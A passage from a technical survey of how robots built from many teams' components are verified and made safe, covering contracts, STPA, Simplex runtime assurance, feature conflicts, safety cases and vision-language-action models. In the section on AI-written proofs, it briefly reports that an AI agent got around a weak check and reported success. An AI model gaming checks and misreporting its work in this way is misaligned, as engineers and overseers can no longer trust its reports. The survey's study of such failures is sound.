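The word "eventually" in the rules is a serious limitation. A detector that takes 0.5 seconds, or even five minutes, to report an obstacle still satisfies them, so they could not have caught the stopping-distance problem. Luckcuck and colleagues leave deadlines for later refinement. They also assume, in their rule for a node with several inputs, that outputs remain available once produced. This was not true of the robot with two cameras, whose queue discarded the old pictures before the third one arrived.

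Several other steps remained unproved. The researchers applied the rules by hand, and no formal argument connects the contracts to the evidence for each node. They did not examine the rover's route-planning library, which they considered reliable because it was widely used. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but RoboBugBench collected 33 real defects from Nav2, the library's successor. The researchers have yet to try the method on a larger robot. They reviewed 56 earlier papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged that the method would suit the systems in 20 of them. Most of the unsuitable systems were swarms or other distributed systems.

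The approach let them replace a node without redoing the rest. They wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it met essentially the same contract. But an engineer would still have to translate the Dafny program into a ROS node by hand, and could make a mistake. In *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) call this step from a model to working code the "last link" and list it among the field's unsolved problems.

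### Stating how components may connect

Many faults that integrators meet are simpler than a missed deadline. A program can find them without proving anything about the robot's movements if it has a description of what each component expects, written in a language that a computer can check.

Early languages of this kind described only the connections. *MROS* (2020) uses RosModel, in which a developer lists the messages each node sends and receives. A tool checks that the types match at both ends and then generates the launch file, so nobody has to type the connections twice.

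The slow detector shows that matching types are not enough. Canelas and colleagues concluded from their study of misconfigurations that a checking tool also needs information about the robot's hardware, surroundings and purpose. *ROSpec* (Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues, 2025) presents a language designed to include this information. The language is used to check each component's settings, the communication between components, and whether the configuration suits the place where the robot will work. The paper models a warehouse robot with 18 components and gives partial specifications for components from 182 questions on a robotics forum. These examples show that the language can express a wide range of real problems, but they are weaker evidence that it would catch new ones, because a study of similar questions had guided its design.

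Developers can also make such checks later, when more is known about the robot. *EzSkiROS* looks for errors just before launch, because developers of a general-purpose component often cannot know where people will use it. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) generates a program that compares the running robot's nodes and connections with those in the design. That comparison would miss a channel outside ROS, such as the shared memory that carries images in Auriga's student car.

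The main obstacle is writing the descriptions. ROS had 34,614 packages ready to install in 2025. If each took one day to describe, one person would need about 150 years to describe them all. The packages' maintainers could share the work, but many of them have not written even ordinary documentation.

### AI that writes the proofs

Until recently, people had to write most formal proofs by hand, which is the main reason verified software is rare. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI coding tools can now write complete proofs, and do so better than earlier systems with specially designed search strategies. An AI model's mistakes in a proof do little harm, because a separate program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

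Some of this work concerns machines that move. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) connects a language model to KeYmaera X, the successor to the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues first used, and the two programs work through a proof over several rounds. The paper applies this method to five difficult case studies and also generates families of controllers that provably meet their objectives. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides a library of theorems that engineers can use in proofs, for example to show that a machine starting in a safe set of states never leaves it.

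The closest parallel to a robot built by many teams comes from general software. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), many AI agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system. Each agent could write a slightly wrong specification for its own part, but if two specifications conflicted, the proof checker would reject the theorem about the whole system. Such a theorem would greatly help robot integrators, but proving it would also require modelling physical things such as brakes and pavement, which the operating system proof did not need.

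AI agents have found it harder to write the code and the proof together. *Vero* (2026), which tests them on software with several modules, found in August 2026 that they still fell short, but these models improve quickly and the result may already be out of date. *Vero* also lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors in specifications that people had checked by hand.

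As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One program for encoding data passed every proof but worked for only one choice of settings, because nobody had specified that it should work for the others. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. The same thing could easily happen with a robot. If an AI model writes a contract requiring the detector to report every obstacle but leaves out the deadline, the model can then prove that the 0.5-second detector meets the contract.

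AI can help to write specifications too, and *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) lists many tools that translate plain-language requirements into formal ones. But a person still has to judge whether the formal requirements match what the robot's users need. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 for part of its proofs, and the remaining task for human reviewers was to check that the theorems expressed the intended properties. For a robot, that means reading the contracts, which are much shorter than the code.

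### Wet pavements and ramps

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof applies to a model, and the robot may differ from it. In the stopping example, the brakes guarantee a deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared on dry pavement. If rain reduces this to 1.5, the robot needs 2.03 metres to stop, even with the original detector. It then fails to stop in time, although every step of the proof is still correct.

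Defenders of formal methods can reply that a contract at least puts the assumption in writing. An integrator who reads "on dry pavement" can ask what happens in the rain, and a program called a *runtime monitor* can check the assumption while the robot operates. Researchers have built several such monitors. Luckcuck and colleagues' method generates them automatically from contracts, but these check only the guarantees, not the assumptions. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends the tool behind this method to ROS 2's long-running tasks.

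A simple check of this kind could have compared Mars Climate Orbiter's own calculations with the file from the ground software. It would have found the discrepancy as soon as the file became usable, five months before the spacecraft was lost.

Some assumptions are harder to check in time. A monitor can measure the detector's delay every time a picture arrives, but it may not be able to measure how well the brakes grip until the robot has to stop. And a monitor cannot check an assumption that nobody has written down. For example, the contract for the brakes specifies dry pavement but not level pavement. On a dry ramp descending 1 metre in every 12, a common slope for wheelchair access, gravity would cancel about 0.8 of the brakes' 2 metres per second squared of deceleration, and the robot would need about 2.4 metres to stop.

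## How can a robot be made safe when no one can predict everything it will do?

A robot can be safe even if nobody can predict every movement it will make, as long as it stays out of a smaller number of dangerous situations, such as heading towards a person it can no longer avoid. Engineers can look for these situations while they design the robot, and they can add software that takes control when the robot gets close to one. The system integrator then has to explain why these measures make the finished robot safe enough to use.

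### When would this command be dangerous?

Traditional hazard analysis starts with individual parts. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, engineers go through the components one at a time, ask how each could fail and work out what would happen next. This works well for a motor that may burn out, but it is less helpful for the delivery robot's kerb guard and crowding guard, which cause trouble while both are working.

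*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the harm and works down. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the method's handbook, which attributes some accidents to "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed". The method has four steps, which an analyst could apply to the delivery robot like this:

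1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is an injury, and the hazards are that the robot moves towards someone too close to avoid, or rolls off the kerb.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of what commands what and what feedback comes back. Both guards command the motor driver. The kerb guard gets feedback about the ground ahead, and the crowding guard gets feedback about people behind.
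3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why the robot might issue an unsafe command, or fail to carry out a safe one.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways a command can be unsafe. The table shows each one for the kerb guard's command to reverse.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The guard does not give it | The robot rolls off the kerb |
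| The guard gives it | A child is standing close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The front wheels have already passed the edge |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot clears the kerb but keeps reversing into someone |

The case involving the child in the second row is the conflict from the earlier example, and the analyst can find it without reading any code or knowing that the crowding guard exists. The fourth step explains how it arises. The kerb guard has no information about what is behind the robot, so it will reverse the robot towards the child. Even when reversing is safe, the motor may not carry out the command, because the driver acts on whichever message arrived last. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes both kinds of scenario. The team could add a requirement that the robot stop, not reverse,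 unless the space behind it is clear.

A robot with ten commands needs only 40 of these questions, far fewer than the million combinations of 20 features. But the questions are open-ended, so someone still has to think of cases like the one with the child.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a prototype two-armed robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation. The researchers used STPA only for the actions of patients and radiographers, and another method for the robot's own functions. They found that a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient's posture had settled, or that a patient might move before the robot had returned to its rest position. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from misreading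 the robot's state, even though no component had failed.

The two analyses led the team to refine all 19 of the robot's original requirements, and STPA contributed to nine of these changes. Under a new requirement, the X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. These changes improve the design, but nobody yet knows how many injuries they would prevent.

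Engineers can also use STPA to look beyond a single machine. *Applying STPA on mixed fleet factory scenarios* analysed mobile robots working alongside people and concluded that the fleet controller's choice of routes could make the whole factory significantly safer. Slides from MIT PSAS (2026), a systems-safety group, list 16 unsafe commands for a system of robotic arms that moors ships.

When two researchers analysed the same car collision-avoidance system, the one using STPA found 22 hazards and the one using FMEA found 21. About half of the STPA hazards were missing from the FMEA list, and eight of the FMEA hazards were missing from the STPA list. None of those eight involved an interaction between components, which fits the claim that STPA is better at finding interactions. But each researcher used a different method, so some of the difference may be due to the researchers. Since each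 analysis missed hazards that the other found, a cautious team would use both methods.

STPA's main weakness is that it depends on the diagram. If the analysts of the driverless car Alice had not drawn a link from the brakes to the lidars, the method would not have added one. It also has no step for estimating how likely or how severe each hazard is, so a team can finish with a long list of hazards without knowing which to tackle first. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts have to reinterpret the steps when a trained neural network issues the commands.

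### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also prepare for dangers they have not listed. In the *Simplex* design, a complex controller normally drives the robot, and a much simpler one is kept in reserve. A decision module monitors the robot's state and switches to the simple controller before the robot reaches a state it could not recover from. Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*.

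According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the reserve controller only has to be simple, verified and able to keep the robot safe or make it safe. It does not have to do the complex controller's job. A delivery robot's reserve controller, for example, might only brake.

This suits a robot whose software nobody fully understands. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots with this protection, includes a proof that the robot stays safe whatever the complex controller's code does. Engineers only need to know which commands the controller can send, such as the highest speed it can request. They can replace its planner without redoing the proof, as long as the range of commands stays the same.

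The hard part is deciding when to switch to the reserve controller. In *SOTER*, the decision module checks the robot at a fixed interval, Δ. It hands over control if any possible commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. The rule uses two intervals because one may pass before the next check and another before the reserve controller runs.

For the delivery robot, the safe region contains every position and speed from which braking would still prevent a collision. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot could travel 0.4 metres in two intervals at its top speed of 2 metres per second. It then needs another 1 metre to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so the reserve controller has to take over when an obstacle is 1.4 metres away.

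When the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, the module has to allow for the complex controller suddenly commanding full acceleration. If full acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, the robot covers 0.22 metres in two intervals. It is then moving at 1.2 metres per second and needs another 0.36 metres to stop, so the boundary is 0.58 metres from the obstacle.

Checking less often makes the robot brake earlier. With checks every half second, the boundary at top speed moves out to 3 metres, and the robot would spend much of its time braking on a busy pavement. The module returns control only when the robot is far enough inside the safe region that no command could take it out within 2Δ, because otherwise the two controllers might keep swapping.

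The same rule works for a drone's battery. If landing from the drone's maximum height takes at most 8% of the charge, and the drone could use up to 2% in two intervals, it has to start landing when the charge falls to 10%.

### Thirty-four crashes

*SOTER* reports that this protection slowed a drone down. The drone flew a short course in 10 seconds with only its normal controller, which sometimes caused collisions, and in 24 seconds with only the reserve controller. With both, it took 14 seconds.

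In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours of simulation. The normal controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and a reserve controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. But the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Each time, the decision module had switched to the reserve controller, but the computer had not run it in time.

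The crashes do not contradict the proof, because it assumes that every program runs on schedule. The researchers used an ordinary operating system, which does not guarantee this, and expected a real-time one to prevent the crashes. The drone's safeguard depended on the same busy processor as the software it was guarding against.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* by splitting one computer into two isolated parts, each with its own processor cores. A neural network steered their small rover from one part, while the other held the monitor, the reserve controller and the connection to the motors. As the rover approached an obstacle, the reserve controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it began a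 safety stop within a tenth of a second.

Isolating the two parts required the researchers to divide the computer's ports between them, and it took several attempts to get messages passing properly. The researchers also found that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. A team that adds a safeguard like this one also adds more software to integrate and test.

### A boundary that held only in theory

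The reserve controller's safe region comes from a model of the robot, and the model can be wrong. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how much this matters on a robot built for city deliveries. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Before it drove, they calculated the positions and headings from which a reserve controller could always bring it back. This calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the controller.

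While the robot drove, the decision module predicted where it would be a short time later and switched controllers if that position was outside the calculated region. The researchers created emergencies by reversing the main controller's steering.

They first simulated 4,000 runs using the same simple equations as the calculation. Looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then tried circular paths in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the real robot.

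| How far ahead the module looked | Furthest from the path, realistic simulator | Furthest from the path, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

The real robot ended up more than 11 metres from its path when it used the setting that the equations had supported. The equations omitted wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The simulator gave a useful warning, but based on its results the team would have chosen 0.5 seconds, which was still slightly too short for the real robot.

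Looking 0.75 seconds ahead kept the robot within its limit, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, so the real robot's safety depends on testing as well as the proof. At that setting, a reserve controller took control 70 times on the circular paths without a violation. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a safeguard that fails in 4% of takeovers would still have about a 6% chance of completing 70 without a failure.

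The researchers also let a neural network drive the robot around an outdoor track three times. Apart from false alarms at the start and finish, a reserve controller took over about once per run, for a second or less, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most, out of the 50 available for each control step.

### Blind monitors and bad places to stop

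Many robots have a runtime monitor, which is simpler than Simplex and checks one rule, such as a speed limit. ROS makes monitors easy to add because any node can subscribe to a topic. A monitor that only listens can raise an alarm, but to block a bad command it has to sit between the planner and the motor driver. The integrator can arrange this by renaming a topic. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) offers largely reusable software for full runtime assurance on ROS robots, though developers still have to write the planners and safeguards for each application.

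A ROS monitor can miss data that does not travel through topics. More basically, it may rely on the same sensor as the software it checks. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network and the monitor both received distances from one lidar. The researchers had good reason to trust the lidar more than the camera, which measures distance less accurately, but lasers can pass straight through glass. If the lidar missed a glass door, the network could drive the rover toward it while the monitor detected no obstacle. A bumper switch or an ultrasonic sensor would be a more independent check, though each has blind spots too.

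An action meant to be safe can itself be dangerous. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which its designers had intended as a cautious response. The drone in *SOTER* lands from wherever it is when its battery runs low, which would be unsafe over a lake. Nesti and colleagues' rover stops and waits for a person to acknowledge the stop. That works in a laboratory corridor but would be dangerous for a delivery robot halfway across a road.

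MammoBot's designers face a similar problem. Its emergency stops follow the same principles as ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025. After a fault, the arms must move to a posture in which they exert little force, so that they cannot press on the patient. But she may be leaning on them because she cannot hold herself up, so the designers must also ensure she has enough support until staff reach her.

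A more sophisticated reserve controller could choose a better place to stop, for example by letting the delivery robot finish crossing the road first. But it would need to detect where the crossing ends and whether a car is coming, which requires much of the perception software that the reserve controller was supposed to work without. Making the controller handle more situations well therefore also makes it harder to verify.

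### Which guard should win?

A robot can have several of these safeguards at once, such as one for collisions and one for the battery. The proof in *SOTER* covers such a combination only if no two safeguards send commands to the same output. It therefore doesn't cover the kerb guard and the crowding guard together, because they share a motor.

*Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014) cites the 2010 Toyota Prius, in which the software for different braking features interacted badly. This reduced drivers' ability to brake and led to several crashes and injuries.

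The usual remedy is to rank the features and have the robot follow the highest-ranked one that is active, but this works poorly at the kerb. The kerb is 40 centimetres ahead, the child is 40 centimetres behind, and each guard is set to keep 50 centimetres clear. If the kerb guard has priority, the robot backs up until the kerb is 50 centimetres away and the child only 30. The kerb guard then switches off, and the crowding guard drives the robot forward until the kerb guard switches on again, so the robot still judders, but closer to the child.

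Bocovich and Atlee propose a rule for each output instead of a ranking of features. The rule for a motor might be to average the commands it receives. At the kerb, the commands to move forward and backward at 0.3 metres per second average to zero, so the robot stands still. In a case study of 24 car features, which form 276 pairs, they needed six rules. A new feature that uses existing outputs requires no new rule.

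But a rule that ignores the reasons for the commands can go wrong. If the crowding guard asked for 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.3, the average would be 0.1 forwards, and a child who kept following the robot could force it off the kerb. Averaging is worse for steering around an obstacle, because the average of left and right is straight ahead. Outputs can also depend on each other, so Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, choose the steering angle first and pass it to the rule for speed, which picks a speed at which the car can turn without skidding.

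Kang (2021), in *Safe Composition through Dynamic Feature Interaction Resolution*, pointed out that sometimes none of the conflicting features gives a safe result for the whole system, so choosing one of them would not help. Two years later, Kang, David Garlan and others worked with Simon Chu on a system in which the features compromise, and tested it on simulated drones. Engineers give each feature a normal requirement and a minimum one. When two features conflict, a program tries to relax their requirements just enough for the robot to satisfy both. At the kerb, it could reduce both required distances from 50 to 40 centimetres, and the robot would stay where it is.

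The drone carrying a donated organ normally had to start landing when its battery fell below 40%. The program could lower that threshold to as little as 20%, but it could not relax the delivery deadline. A second drone, on patrol, normally had to stay more than 10 metres from a pursuer and 20 metres from the edge of the map, and the program could reduce each distance to as little as 2 metres. Chu and colleagues ran each random scenario twice with relaxed requirements and twice with a fixed priority.

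They scored each run by how far the drone was from breaking its normal requirements, with negative scores for violations. Relaxing the requirements gave a better average across the features for both drones. The organ drone's average was still negative, because there is little room for compromise between landing and flying on. At the edge of the map, the patrol drone's worst score was −22 with relaxed requirements and −46 with a fixed priority, and both approaches broke the minimum requirement.

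The researchers expected their method to guarantee the minimum requirements more reliably than a fixed priority, but concluded that it did not. They suggest that if one requirement is critical, it may be better to always give it priority. Compromise therefore suits flexible preferences, such as how much space to leave around people, better than hard limits, such as the edge of a kerb. Both approaches require the software to detect the conflict first, and Chu and colleagues' detector can do so only if somebody has listed what each feature changes.

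### Putting the argument in writing

The integrator can connect the evidence about different parts of the robot, from the hazard analysis, tests, proofs and safeguards, in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that the delivery robot will not injure pedestrians on dry, level pavements at up to 2 metres per second. Smaller claims support it, for example that the robot detects pedestrians within 0.2 seconds and that its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second squared. Test results or a proof support each smaller claim.

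UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, centres on the safety case. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise accident, was one of its main authors. A company has to state its claims and support them with evidence. It also has to go through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and either deal with each one or explain why it does not apply. Assessors independent of the development team then check the result. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles.

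The company also has to keep checking its claims after the robot goes into service, using measurements called *safety performance indicators*. If the safety case relies on the brakes slowing the robot at 2 metres per second squared, the fleet can record its deceleration at every hard stop. Frequent readings of 1.8 would show that the claim is wrong before anyone is hurt. This improves on older practice. According to slides from MIT PSAS (2026) on warehouse robots, traditional machine-safety standards assume that engineers can specify all behaviour in advance, list every fault and validate the machine once. These assumptions don't hold for a large fleet of robots whose software keeps changing.

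The integrator usually has to rely on other people for some of the safety evidence. A developer's evidence that a component is safe depends on assumptions about the robot it will be used in. Unless a contract records those assumptions, the integrator has to retest the component, narrow the safety claim, or use the evidence without knowing whether it applies to this robot.

Nesti and colleagues' rover illustrates the risk. They chose its speed limits by experiment because its wheels slipped on the smooth corridor floor, and they made the zones at its sides smaller because the corridor was only 2 metres wide. Their paper explains both choices. But a team that copied only the software would get numbers that had passed safety tests, with no sign that they were chosen for one rover in one corridor. On a heavier robot, the zones could be too small to prevent a collision.

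Small doubts like these add up. Suppose a robot has 20 components, and each relies on one unwritten assumption that has a 2% chance of being false on this robot. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one assumption is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, even though each component's evidence would look convincing by itself.

It is hard to measure whether safety cases prevent accidents, since companies seldom publish them in full and serious accidents are rare. The best-known failure of a safety case involved a crewed aircraft, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was recent, and an independent adviser had taken part in preparing it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people responsible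 had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

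## Do learned controllers and AI-written code make the whole easier or harder to understand?

A conventional delivery robot has separate programs for perception, planning and control, and an engineer can inspect the messages between them. Some newer robots instead use a *learned controller*, a neural network trained on data to produce the robot's actions or plans. One network can replace several hand-written components and the interfaces between them. AI models also write a growing share of ordinary code. In both cases, more of the robot's behaviour comes from networks or code that no person wrote.

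### From pictures to movements

The most general learned controllers are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which Kadam and Parsa (2026) survey in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers then train it on recordings of robots so that it outputs movements. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

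At time t, the network receives an observation oₜ, which consists of camera images, an instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints. It computes

π(Aₜ | oₜ), where Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁]

Here π gives the probability of each possible *chunk* Aₜ, the next H actions in order. Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf.

1. The software cuts the images into patches and the instruction into pieces of words, and converts each piece into a list of numbers.
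2. The network combines the lists through many layers of arithmetic, using its weights.
3. It produces a chunk of movements. RT-2, the first VLA, wrote them as text tokens, each standing for one small range of values. If a gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way and 256 tokens cover that range, each token covers about 0.4 millimetres. Newer models such as π₀ start with random numbers and refine them into a smooth chunk.
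4. A low-level controller turns the movements into motor commands. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

No step requires a list of obstacles or a planned path, so nobody has to agree on the format, units or timing of messages that carry them.

Many VLAs still have more than one part. In some, a slow vision-language model sends a fast action network a list of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. In others, a high-level model sends a separate controller instructions a person can read, such as "pick up the cup" or a path drawn on the image.

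### 109,504 lines of C++

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, on humanoid robot software, argues that the interfaces between controllers are part of the problem. Humanoids have usually had one controller for walking and another for handling objects, so they walk, stop, steady themselves and then reach. But lifting something changes a robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach, so separate teams would have to describe all these effects to each other. Figure instead trained networks to control the whole body. One of them, with 10 million weights, keeps the robot balanced and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

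A network that outputs a single motor command could prevent some interaction faults. It cannot have the conflict between the delivery robot's kerb guard and crowding guard, but it might still back the robot into the child if its training included few similar situations.

Figure reports that its robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts. The number of lines of code Figure removed doesn't show how many faults it removed with them.

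Helix 02 also has interfaces between its own networks. One network interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes goals as lists of numbers to another network, which sets joint targets 200 times a second. The balance network commands the motors 1,000 times a second. An engineer can record the lists of numbers, but they have no written definitions, unlike the fields of a ROS message. This could make accidents harder to investigate. After the Tempe crash, investigators could list how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian at each moment because the software used explicit categories.

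Some developers train VLAs to write out intermediate steps before acting, such as a plan and the positions of objects. Kadam and Parsa report that one such method raised a model's success rate by 28 percentage points. Engineers can check this text, but a VLA can write a sensible plan and then move in a way that doesn't follow it.

### A different gripper

A VLA still has to work with cameras, motors and a gripper, and its requirements for them are often unwritten. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) ran five downloadable VLAs on simulated robot arms and changed parts of the robot. The table gives the number of successes in 120 trials.

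| Model | Original robot | New gripper | Base turned 15° | Base turned 15°, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 116 | 3 | 114 | not applicable |
| π₀.₅ | 108 | 11 | 25 | 110 |
| OpenVLA | 96 | 3 | 18 | 87 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 113 | 14 | 55 | 113 |
| τ₀-VLA | 116 | 15 | 74 | 114 |

The new gripper could lift the test object when a simple script controlled it. The researchers then tested the new appearance and the new mechanics separately. With only the new appearance, X-VLA succeeded in 0 of 100 trials and GR00T in 72. With only the new mechanics, X-VLA succeeded in 43 and GR00T in 29. The same gripper therefore caused problems for different reasons in the two networks, which an integrator could not have learned from its data sheet.

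Turning the base caused a more familiar fault. Four of the models output movements relative to the gripper's current position, using the original robot's directions. With the base turned by 15 degrees, a 10-centimetre movement ends about 2.6 centimetres from where it should. Hwang and colleagues made six small test movements, measured where the gripper went and calculated a correction, without retraining the networks. A conventional planner with the wrong angle would also fail, but engineers can normally set the angle in its configuration.

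A separate settings file can change what a network's output means. Many VLAs output a number z for each direction of movement, and the robot's software converts it with the formula

movement = low + z × (high − low)

The settings file supplies the low and high values. If z is 0.75 and the range is −2 to 2 centimetres, the arm moves 1 centimetre. With a range of −4 to 4, it moves 2 centimetres. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, replayed 28 successful recordings in simulation using the settings from a similar set of tasks, and only two still succeeded. A live robot might do better, because the network cannot use new pictures to correct its course in a replay. The fault resembles the units mistake on Mars Climate Orbiter because every message has the right format. Engineers can find it by comparing the two settings files before the robot moves.

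Timing also affects how often a learned controller succeeds. In a simulated task from *VLALagBench* (2026), the target moved at 0.1 metres per second and the network, π₀.₅, took 0.2 seconds to respond, long enough for the target to move 2 centimetres. The network succeeded 48.5% of the time when the robot paused during each calculation and 81.5% of the time when the robot kept moving.

### Training data from many teams

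Replacing code with a neural network doesn't necessarily reduce the number of contributors, because many people may supply its training data. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that many academic vision-language-action models use, contains more than a million recordings of 22 types of robot from 21 institutions. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of papers report the quantity of their training data in incompatible units or don't report it.

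A fault in the recording equipment can affect the finished robot. People often produce training data by steering a robot remotely. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) warns that if the controls respond late or unevenly, operators overcorrect and the recorded movements become less smooth. A network trained on those recordings may copy the jerky movements. An engineer who later searched the robot's code for the cause would find nothing wrong, because the delay was in equipment used months earlier.

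Different developers can also start from the same trained network, and any weakness in it could pass to every robot based on it. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), both top entries in a 2025 competition for simulated household robots built on π₀.₅. The 2026 entry described in the paper uses π₀.₅ for most tasks but hands 14 of them to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, because the agent could solve some tasks that the learned policy could not. The project had aimed for a single policy but ended up with two components to join.

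These findings suggest that VLAs remove many written interfaces and leave a smaller number of poorly documented ones. They do not show whether robots with VLAs have more or fewer interaction faults than similar robots without them. That would require a direct comparison, and none appears to have been published.

### What can engineers prove about a network?

Neural networks are hard to read, but engineers can prove some things about their outputs. Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed, in metres per second, from its distance d to an obstacle:

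speed = max(0, d) − max(0, d − 1)

Each "max" is one artificial neuron, which is off when its value is zero and on otherwise. The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1 for any distance from 0 to 2 metres. A crude method calculates limits for each neuron separately. The first is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so this method proves only that the speed is at most 2. A better method splits the range at 1 metre. Up to 1 metre, the second neuron is off and the speed equals d, which is at most 1. Beyond 1 metre, both neurons are on and the speed is d − (d − 1), which is exactly 1, so the requirement holds for the whole range.

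A network with n neurons of this kind has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard set of test cases from aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 neurons each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Verification programs handle such networks by ruling out large groups of patterns at once.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop verification. *Open-loop* verification checks a network's output for a range of inputs, for example whether an image classifier gives the right answer despite a little noise. *Closed-loop* verification also includes the machine that the network controls, for example to check whether a car keeps a safe distance for a certain time. Closed-loop verification is harder because each output changes the next input. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich,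 can do both, but the competition tests only open-loop verification. CORA entered nine of the competition's benchmarks, including some with image classifiers, but none with a vision-language-action model (VLA).

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) cites new work that splits a network into parts with assumptions and guarantees, much like the contracts between a robot's components. Even with unlimited computing power, however, engineers would struggle to state the right requirement for a VLA. To prove that a robot never moves towards a person, they would have to define mathematically which of all possible camera images contain a person. It is easier to specify that a little noise should barely change the output, but proving this doesn't show that the original output was safe.

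Many developers limit what a learned controller can make a robot do, an approach related to runtime assurance. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that robots usually cap the size and speed of a VLA's movements. Two arms can each obey their caps and still hit each other, so they need a further check. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts a VLA's movements and gives conditions under which the whole arm, and anything it holds, will avoid moving obstacles. The VLA doesn't need retraining, but the filter needs accurate information about the obstacles and the held object. If the robot picks up a long pan and the filter's model includes only the handle, the pan can hit someone even though the filter is working as designed.

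Other developers give some of this job to a second AI model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind reasoning model that directs a VLA and can stop the robot when a person comes too close. The company measures this ability with benchmarks, which test it without proving that it always works.

### Code that builds and then fails

AI-written code, unlike a network's weights, is readable. The best evidence about its integration faults in robots comes from *ROSTrans*, in which Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models 108 tasks converting code from ROS 1 to ROS 2, then built the results and ran the nodes. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 10.9% of the tests on its first attempt.

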